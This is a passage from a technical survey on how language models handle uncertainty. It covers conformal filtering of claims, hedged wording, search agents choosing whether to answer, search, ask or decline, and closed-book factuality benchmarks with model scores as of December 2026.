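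According to *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model that splits or labels the claims badly can also weaken the guarantee. A gate can discard many claims even without a strict error limit. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), a claim-level gate for GPT-5.4-nano kept only 31.8 percent of claims while holding the share contradicted by a reference below 30 percent.

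### Claims that depend on one another

Suppose the Earhart draft had continued "She left the city as a child." If the system deletes Wichita, "the city" refers to nothing, and the sentence depends on a claim the system has rejected. The problem is worse in a proof or calculation, where a step can be correct but unjustified without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto treat a text as factual if each claim is true separately. Making a claim less specific does less damage than deleting it, because later sentences still have something to refer to. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* reports that its edits preserved most such links.

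Errors can also depend on one another. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of its biography may be wrong, and multiplying the claims' probabilities would give a misleading estimate of the chance that they are all correct. Conformal factuality avoids this problem because it calibrates on whole answers, which reflect any dependence among their claims.

### Linguistic calibration

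Marking a doubtful claim with a hedge such as "possibly" lets the system keep the detail without presenting it as certain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for this because confidence signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones so poorly that selective answering withholds many right answers. In their simulation, a system using a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52 percent of right answers to cut the error rate from 25 to 5 percent. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28 percent. They cite AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

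A hedge helps only if readers can tell from it how far to trust the claim. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) base their definition of linguistic calibration on this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Readers use a model's text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a medical note leads doctors to put 60 percent on one diagnosis, that diagnosis should be correct in 60 percent of such cases.

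They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic, had another model summarise them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward

ln(probability that the reader gives to the right answer)

A text receives a reward of −0.05 if it leads the reader to assign 95 percent probability to the right answer, and −3.0 if it leads the reader to assign 5 percent. The expected reward is highest when the reader's probabilities equal the true ones. The researchers trained a network to imitate a reader, to avoid paying people to read every sample.

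Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's texts than from those of a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were correct about as often. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which were not in the training data. However, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the test measures what the text conveys rather than how people would use it.

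Individual hedges could still mislead. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer, the model wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The model was right to express doubt, but neither country was correct.

### Whether hedges match the model's confidence

Current models rarely hedge this informatively unless developers train or prompt them to. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured whether the wording of each claim matches the model's own confidence:

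faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is a language model's rating of how firmly the text states a claim, and confidence is how well the claim agrees with 20 further samples. For example, a model might write "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" and repeat both facts in every sample. If "possibly" is rated 0.5 for decisiveness, the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.5, so faithfulness is one minus their average, or 0.75. The 16 models tested mostly did badly, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent. The decisiveness ratings are imprecise, correlating at about 0.67 with human ratings of short answers.

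A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently, for example by always using "perhaps" when it is 80 percent confident. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it. When they used this average to predict GPT-5's confidence, the error was 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 26 points on other datasets.

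Most models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across datasets, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn much less from which hedge such a model chooses than from whether it hedges at all.

A model can hedge faithfully and still be poorly calibrated, because if it repeats the same mistake in every sample, it will faithfully state that mistake without a hedge. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can fix. The difference between faithfulness and calibration also helps to explain why Liu, Yona and colleagues found that training models to match confidence to accuracy could make their hedges less faithful.

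Blanket hedging, which attaches the same confidence to every claim, can be well calibrated, but it cannot help a reader choose which claims to check. Band and colleagues therefore also checked that their model's stated confidence covered a wide range.

### How readers interpret hedges

Readers disagree about what hedges mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17 to 89 percent, averaging 42 percent. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common, or when its consequences are more severe than those of an equally common event. Readers may therefore think a dangerous side effect is more likely than a mild one when an answer uses the same hedge for both.

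Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give a probability range for each of 80 hedged answers. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher probabilities than other speakers did, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower ones. A developer who tunes hedges for English readers can't assume that translations will convey the same confidence.

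Replacing words with percentages removes some of this ambiguity, but only helps if the percentages are well calibrated. Terranova and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, stated percentages were less well calibrated than hedges, repeated sampling or token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues add that "an 80% chance" may describe the model's subjective confidence rather than how often it is right. A less specific claim, such as "born in Kansas", avoids the problem because it has no expression of confidence to interpret.

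### Scores that reward saying little

Many tests of long answers report the share of claims that are right. The Earhart paragraph scores 100 percent on that measure after either edit, and so would a reply that said only that she was a person. Vaguer answers can therefore score higher without any gain in knowledge. Accuracy rose unexpectedly after Band and colleagues' first training stage, which they attribute to less precise claims. Jiang and colleagues deliberately used a grader that did not penalise general answers in the comparison where their 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o.

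Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers still contain any claim after filtering, and how many of those are entirely correct. They also test whether the edited text contains enough correct information to answer the original question. This test catches filters that keep harmless background but delete the fact the user asked for.

Measures of retained detail don't penalize a model for drafting too little. Both Huang and colleagues and *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* compare the edited text with the model's draft, so a model that drafts two safe sentences and keeps both is scored as losing no detail. To detect this, a tester has to count the correct claims as well as measure the share of claims that are correct. In biographies written by Becker and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the share of supported claims rose while their number fell by about half.

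## Research agents that can answer, search, ask or decline

A research agent is a language model that can use tools, typically to query a search engine, open web pages and ask the user questions. For each question it receives, it can answer from memory, search, ask the user or decline. A search could settle many of the doubtful claims in a long answer.

Such an agent still depends on parametric memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. An agent whose weights link PGGB only with genetics may add "genome" to its query and never find the Production Guild. The agent also uses memory to interpret what it finds and fill gaps between sources. A research report may also contain hundreds of statements, too many to look up one by one.

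### The value of each option

As before, answering from memory has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, and declining scores 0. Suppose L is 3, and a search leads to a right answer 90 percent of the time, a wrong one 5 percent and a decision to decline 5 percent. If the search costs 0.1 points in time and money, it is worth

0.9 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.65

Answering from memory is worth 4p − 3, which exceeds 0.65 only when p is above about 0.91. In general, if searching has a positive value V, the agent should answer from memory only when

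p > (L + V) / (1 + L)

When V = 0, this is the ordinary threshold, which is 75 percent in this example. The higher threshold applies only before the search. After searching, the agent cannot recover the resources it used, so it should give any answer that has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

Without search, the best policy for the five questions in the earlier example (with chances of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1) earned 1.0 points at L = 3. With this search tool, the agent should answer the first from memory and search for the other four, which earns 0.8 + 4 × 0.65 = 3.4 points. Searching for all five would earn 3.25, so choosing when to search adds only 0.15. The choice matters more when each search deducts more points. With a deduction of 0.5 points per search, the selective policy earns 1.8 points and searching every time earns 1.25.

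An unreliable search tool can be worse than none. If searches led to a right answer 60 percent of the time, a wrong answer 20 percent of the time and no answer 20 percent of the time, each search would score −0.1 on average after the original deduction for searching. The agent should then ignore the tool and go back to the 75 percent threshold.

Asking is best when only the user has the missing information. For example, if an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog, the agent can't find the dog's weight by searching. If the agent loses 0.2 points for asking the owner, but can then calculate the right dose 98 percent of the time, its expected score from asking is 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72.

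There is less research on asking than on declining. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that earlier tests of abstention in medical models do not distinguish what should happen after the model declines. *EARS* (2026) describes a benchmark, ConfuseBench, on which models struggled to identify why they were uncertain. An agent needs to know this to choose between asking and searching. *EARS* also describes two training methods, Learning to Clarify, which teaches a model when to ask instead of guessing what the user meant, and Abstain-R1, which trains a model to decline an underspecified request and ask for clarification.

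### Adaptive retrieval

In adaptive retrieval, a system searches only when the model seems to need it. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) describes systems that base this decision on token probabilities, agreement among samples or activations, which are the same signals a gate uses.

Even without a gate, models are somewhat more likely to search when they need to. *Search2Skill* (2026) gave four Qwen3 models science questions and the option to search. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on ones they got right. As with P(IK), a general sense of difficulty could explain much of this gap.

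Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested commercial products on 400 multiple-choice questions that included a "not enough information" option. Half concerned well-known facts and half concerned news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20 percent of the news questions, though it got 38 of those 39 right. It declined 90 of the 152 news questions that it did not search for, when a search would probably have found the answer. (The researchers could not reliably detect searches by the Gemini and Claude models they tested.)

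Part of this selectiveness comes from the wording of the questions. When a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok searched 98 to 99 percent of the time. Without such a cue, GPT-5 mini searched 82 percent of the time and Grok 77 percent. A question about an obscure fact from 1950 also lacks such a cue, so these results may overstate how often the products search for older facts they don't know.

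### Rewards that charge for search

A developer can train a model to search selectively by reducing its reward when it searches. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains models that also handle images, multiplies the accuracy score for a right answer by a factor between 0 and 1 if the model searched. MASH uses a similar reward and treats a search as a sign that the model does not know the answer. After training, an operator can leave the search tool on, or remove it and count every attempted search as an abstention.

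Gul and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a reward answers from memory only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the best expected reward from seeking help. If a search halves the reward and leads to a right answer 60 percent of the time, its expected reward is 0.3, so the model should answer from memory whenever its chance of being right is above 30 percent.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on three sets of questions. Their strictest reward is zero for an attempt that searches if another attempt at the same question was right without searching. Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, each with zero to two searches, chosen at random. Without that step, several runs ended with a model that never searched. The table gives accuracy and the average number of searches per question.

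| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26%, 0 | 27%, 0 | 9%, 0 |
| Free searches (Search-R1) | 57%, 1.0 | 56%, 3.0 | 45%, 3.0 |
| MASH, strictest reward | 56%, 0.6 | 53%, 1.1 | 46%, 1.6 |

MASH kept nearly all the accuracy with far fewer searches. Without the search tool, the same model answered 36 percent of Natural Questions and got 57 percent of those right. A model trained with DPO to abstain answered 40 percent and got 56 percent of those right, but its training required labels showing which questions it could answer.

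With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, both models score slightly above the always-abstain baseline. With a penalty of 3, they score about −26 and −30 points per 100 questions. MASH withholds the reward for a wrong answer but adds no further penalty, so its threshold depends on how heavily it penalises searches, not on how much harm an error would do. An operator who needs a strict threshold would have to add a gate or a penalty for wrong answers.

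The quality of the search tool during training also affects how often a model relies on it. When Gul and colleagues replaced the tool with a helper that always returned the right answer, the model in every run learned within 50 training steps to ask for help on every question. It would have earned more reward by answering known questions from memory, but it found the easier strategy first.

### Credit for declining after a search

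Search agents also need to decline when their searches fail. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several facts by searching Wikipedia. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model declined 1 percent of the questions. When declining earned a fixed credit of 0.05, a model without preliminary fine-tuning declined 99.9 percent, the same collapse that occurs in closed-book training.

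The AWA-RL method sets the credit for declining a question at 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly and γ is a "courage" setting. With γ = 0.2, the credit is 0.13 when p is 50 percent and 0.45 when p is 5 percent. The method also adjusts the credit if the model declines more or less often than expected. The table shows results after preliminary fine-tuning, averaged over three datasets, with points calculated from the shares.

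| Credit for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 at L = 1 | Points per 100 at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 | −33.1 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 | −1.9 |

The paper's preferred setting is γ = 0.2 because it has the highest harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answering, a measure that favours answering. At a penalty of 3, the large fixed credit does best and is the only setting in the table that beats declining every question. AWA-RL's clearer advantage is that it avoided collapse when training began without the preliminary fine-tuning.

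### Excessive search

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied searches that raise costs without improving the reply. They used 1,188 questions, half unanswerable because of a false premise, a missing detail or an unknown answer. Averaged over eight of their nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 58 to 71 percent, and the models declined 50 percent of the unanswerable questions with search, down from 53 percent without it. The ninth model, Hermes3-3B, declined 61 percent without search and 28 percent with it, which accounts for much of the average fall that the paper reports.

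Search results strongly affect whether a model declines to answer. Six models declined 89 to 99 percent of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16 to 20 percent of the time when every one seemed to support an answer. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer, presumably because people rarely write pages stating facts such as that tigers don't lay eggs.

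When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 rounds, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but the cost per correct reply kept rising. Prompting models to consider whether a question had an answer cut that cost by about a quarter. It also raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50 to 60 percent, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 1.5 points. These tests focus on faulty questions, so they are weaker evidence of how models handle sound questions whose answers are missing from their memory.

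### Errors across a whole run

If an agent relies on ten remembered facts, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) that all ten are right. But the errors are often correlated, as they are among the claims in a biography.

If an agent relies on ten facts that are each right 95 percent of the time, all ten could be right in as few as 50 percent of runs, if no run contains two errors, or as many as 95 percent, if the errors always occur together. So an agent could be perfectly calibrated at every step and still give no reliable estimate for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and show that multiplying the step confidences misestimates the confidence for the whole run by an amount that depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. An agent with a limited search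 budget should first check the facts that many later steps depend on.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores a run by its last, lowest or average step confidence. If four steps have confidences of 0.95, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, these scores are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.85, while multiplying the four confidences gives 0.49. The last-step score is high even though the second step was little better than a coin toss. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses labelled runs to learn how to turn the token probabilities of a whole run into a single score.

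Stated confidence is a weak guide during a run. In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

### Confidence in browsing tasks

BrowseComp is an OpenAI test of questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseConf* (2025) asked agents to state their confidence in their answers to these questions. When DeepSeek-V3.1, the most accurate agent, stated 90 to 94 percent confidence, it was right 53 percent of the time. The confidence scores still ranked answers usefully, since accuracy was close to zero below 70 percent confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95 percent.

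*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest agents now exceed 90 percent accuracy on BrowseComp, and introduces 544 harder questions built from links between Wikipedia pages. GPT-5.5 answered 35 percent of these correctly, with a calibration error of 48 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16 percent with an error of 31 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 percent with an error of 72. Some replies gave no confidence, which makes the calibration figures less precise. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of the same kind, computes calibration error with five bins.

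Confidence again worked better for ranking attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 9 percent of the LoHoSearch questions in a single attempt. Choosing the most confident of 16 attempts raised this to 25 percent, which beat majority voting. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 38 percent of the questions.

Searching can make an agent overconfident. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They measured its confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

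| Setting | Natural Questions, accuracy | Confidence when wrong | HotpotQA, accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 15.5% | 88% | 18.7% | 86% |
| Prompted to search | 34.3% | 90% | 22.4% | 91% |
| Trained to search | 43.1% | 95% | 27.4% | 97% |

Search did not help the model with the questions in the confidence columns, which it answered wrong, so all the added confidence there was unjustified. On HotpotQA, prompting the model to search raised its overall accuracy by less than 4 points and its confidence in these wrong answers by 5 points.

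Running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, where confidence in wrong answers fell from 97 to 89 percent on one set. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search engine returns results whether or not they help. This is plausible, but the two tools were also tested on different subjects.

They also trained search agents with a reward that always ranks a right answer above a wrong one and adjusts both for stated confidence. On SimpleQA Verified, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15 and left accuracy at 41 percent. RLCR lowered the error further, to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 24 percent. MASH, which penalizes searches, had an error of 0.47, so penalizing searches does not by itself make stated confidence accurate.

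### When search is unavailable or finds nothing

An agent should respond differently when a search finds no support than when it cannot search at all. Suppose a draft answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, and searches find support for 90 percent of true drafts and 10 percent of false ones. If the search engine is down, the chance stays at 80 percent, and at L = 3 the agent should give the answer and say that it comes from memory. If the search works but finds no support, the chance falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent, and the agent should decline.

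When Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested the five models without a search tool, the models declined 43 to 77 percent of the news questions and at most 0.5 percent of the well-known ones. GPT-5 mini answered half of the news questions and got 72 percent of those right. That accuracy is surprisingly high for events after its training, and some of the answers were probably easy to guess from the options.

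In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested unhelpful search results more directly. They took BrowseComp questions that four open models had got wrong from memory and supplied passages instead of a search tool. Most conversations also included the model's own wrong answer, stated earlier by the model or the user. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer.

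| Model | No passages | On topic, without the answer | Part of the evidence, without the answer | Evidence with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 42% | 57% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 84% | 44% | 63% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69% | 67% | 78% | 97% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The models had already failed these questions from memory, so they should usually have declined when they weren't given the answer. Gemma and Qwen often did so when the passages were unhelpful, but Nemotron almost never did. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, 59 percent of the answers given repeated the earlier mistake if the conversation had presented it as a tentative guess, and 82 percent if it had presented it as certain. This is the clearest measurement here of agents falling back on what they first remembered, although the models may have been copying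 the conversation as much as relying on memory. The categories record whether a reply committed to an answer, but not whether it also warned that the passages lacked the answer.

An earlier mistake can persist even when the evidence is available. A confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16 percentage points, even though the supplied passages contained the correct answer. When Qwen and Nemotron could search, they often did not open the decisive page even though it was the first result. Returning 20 results instead of five raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 percentage points but had no clear effect on accuracy.

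In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage already in its instructions, Nemotron also kept searching until its budget ran out and returned no answer. A user who receives nothing cannot tell whether the agent found no evidence or ran out of turns.

### A sequence of checks

An agent with no source document could apply these findings in the following order.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. If the question lacks a detail that only the user has, ask for it. | Partial. Prompts help models notice unanswerable questions, but models are poor at identifying why they are uncertain. |
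| 2. If the answer may have changed since training, search, even if the question mentions no date. | Good for recent news. With search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 37 to 83 percent. |
| 3. Otherwise, draft an answer from memory and estimate its chance of being right with a recalibrated signal. | Good for questions like those used to fit the signal, weaker for others. |
| 4. Release the draft if that chance is above (L + V)/(1 + L). If not, search. | The formula is exact, but V is an estimate. MASH shows that training can teach a similar choice. |
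| 5. Keep the draft out of the conversation while searching. | Indirect. An earlier wrong answer lowered accuracy in tests with supplied passages. |
| 6. Open the relevant page and pass the supporting text to the model. | Good for two agents. A decisive passage raised accuracy by 51 and 22 points over an irrelevant one. |
| 7. Limit the number of searches and reserve a final turn for the reply. | Partial. One model gained little after about seven rounds, and the best limit will vary with the task. |
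| 8. If the search finds no support, lower the estimate and apply the ordinary threshold, t. | Follows from probability. Search tends to raise models' confidence in wrong answers, so software may have to make the adjustment. |
| 9. Tell the user which statements come from memory and which searches failed. | Little direct evidence. These experiments measured whether agents answered, not whether they disclosed where an answer came from. |

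## Closed-book benchmarks and current results

A search agent may score well because of its search tool, so closed-book benchmarks test the model on parametric memory alone, with tools turned off. Testers ask questions with short, checkable answers and count correct answers, errors and abstentions. The main benchmarks differ in their question selection, instructions about declining, and scoring rules.

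### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released the SimpleQA benchmark in 2024. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time. One person wrote the question and answer, a second person answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if their answers matched. Most questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. A language model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

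SimpleQA's summary measure, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and i the share answered incorrectly,

F = 2c / (1 + c + i)

An extra guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. In Kalai and colleagues' test with plain questions, GPT-5-mini's counts give an F-score of 0.23, so its score would rise with any guess that had more than a 12 percent chance of being right. Even a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer would raise that threshold to 50 percent. The F-score therefore gives some credit for caution but still rewards many guesses that are probably wrong.

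SimpleQA has little room left for improvement when models can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1 percent, and that about 3 percent of the questions are thought to contain errors. The test is much harder when models answer from memory, and the best of the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study scored 71 percent.

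Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified in 2025. It has 1,000 of the 4,326 questions in the original SimpleQA. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions with unreliable answers. Both sets are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from sources such as official documentation and then revise or discard the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tested the questions on models from many companies to keep the set difficult.

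The model gets no tools. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the correct answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

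The main measure, now called the net score, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions, so the error penalty L is 1. Partial answers and abstentions count as 0. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest of 36 models, with 4.8, and a system that always declined would have come fourth with 0.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores on version 1.1 are not directly comparable with those on the first version.

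### What the "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience also has a measure called the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + declined)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This differs from both the share of all questions answered wrongly and the share of the model's answers that are wrong (selective risk). The next table shows the difference for four models from the 2025 launch. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and exclude partial answers.

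| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models but the highest share of wrong answers among those it gave. Declining most questions kept the rate low, but its factual recall was so poor that most of the answers it gave were wrong.

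News reports often misstate what the hallucination rate measures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". If the model got half the questions right, a rate of 4.2 percent would mean wrong answers to 2.1 percent of all questions. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains the measure correctly, but its subtitle says that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than the open model GLM-5.2. That is true of their rates, 86 and 28 percent, but the ratio of their wrong answers also depends on how many questions each got right.

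The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57 percent. If it then learns the answers to five of the questions it declined and makes no new mistakes, the rate becomes 12/16, or 75 percent.

This affects Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking that gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. In the example, the model's contribution to the index would fall from 10.0 to 9.7 points after it learned five more answers, while the net score would rise from 67 to 72.

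### The standing in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The best net score has risen from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, although the newer set leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8 percent, which again shows that a low rate does not require much knowledge.

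A net score of 67 with 79 percent accuracy means that Fable answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. These are the counts in the example above, so its hallucination rate is about 57 percent (between 51 and 63, allowing for rounding). Fable is the most accurate model, but it gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, rather than abstaining. Only about 13 percent of its answers are wrong because it answers so many questions correctly.

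Fable therefore leads only when the penalty for wrong answers is mild. With 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions, it beats the always-abstain baseline up to a penalty of about 6.6. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29. Fable might decline more often if the prompt stated that penalty, but this test does not measure this.

### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

A comparison from September 2026 shows how much the ranking can depend on the penalty. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports results on the first version of the test for Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon had 50 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15 percent. Astra had 63 percent accuracy and a rate of 51 percent. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share answered wrongly:

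- Argon: 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 percent
- Astra: 0.51 × 37 = 18.9 percent

The rest of the table follows from these figures, with partial answers counted as declined.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Declined | 42.5% | 18.1% |
| Selective risk | 13% | 23% |
| Points per 100 at L = 0 | 50 | 63 |
| Points per 100 at L = 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Points per 100 at L = 3 | 27.5 | 6.4 |
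| Points per 100 at L = 9 | −17.5 | −106.8 |

The published net scores, 42 and 43, are effectively tied. With 6,000 questions, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 2.5 points between two equally good models if their results were independent.

The two models score the same when 50 − 7.5L = 63 − 18.9L, which gives a penalty of about 1.14. Astra scores higher below that penalty and Argon scores higher above it. Because the published figures are rounded, the true break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.3. Per 100 questions, Astra gives about 24 more answers than Argon, 13 more right and 11 more wrong. On balance, 53 percent of those extra answers are right, so they are worth giving only when the confidence threshold is below 53 percent, the threshold that corresponds to a penalty of 1.14.

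Astra is therefore the better choice for a quiz app, and Argon is better for a service where one error cancels three right answers (L = 3). At that penalty, Astra is only slightly better than a program that declines every question. Neither model declines often enough by default for a penalty of 9.

Argon's accuracy is 5 points below that of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have lost some knowledge, or it may be declining questions that the older model would have guessed correctly, and the comparison doesn't show which.

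### Unanswerable questions and reasoning

AbstentionBench mainly tests whether models decline questions that nobody can answer as asked, and includes answerable questions for comparison. A language model judges whether each reply abstains. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions that the tested model declines. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on this measure, so testers also need the abstention rate on answerable questions.

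Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models in 2025 and found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than comparable models without it, even on mathematics and science. Training with a right-or-wrong reward could explain this drop, since Shi and colleagues found that such training nearly eliminates refusals of unanswerable problems.

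Newer results suggest that reasoning does not always have this effect. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, many of them about obscure or invented artworks and research papers. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning turned on, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. The two studies used different models and different questions, and noticing that a question lacks a detail is a different skill from noticing that one remembers little about a minor painter.

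The models in that experiment also declined questions about invented items more readily than questions about obscure real ones. An obscure title may appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one does not appear at all. Tests that use made-up names may therefore overstate how well a model will decline questions about obscure real things.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues' main test, HalluHard, covers long answers in conversations. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The prompts require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim. Software then samples five claims from each reply, searches for the source cited for each one and checks the claim against the source's full text.

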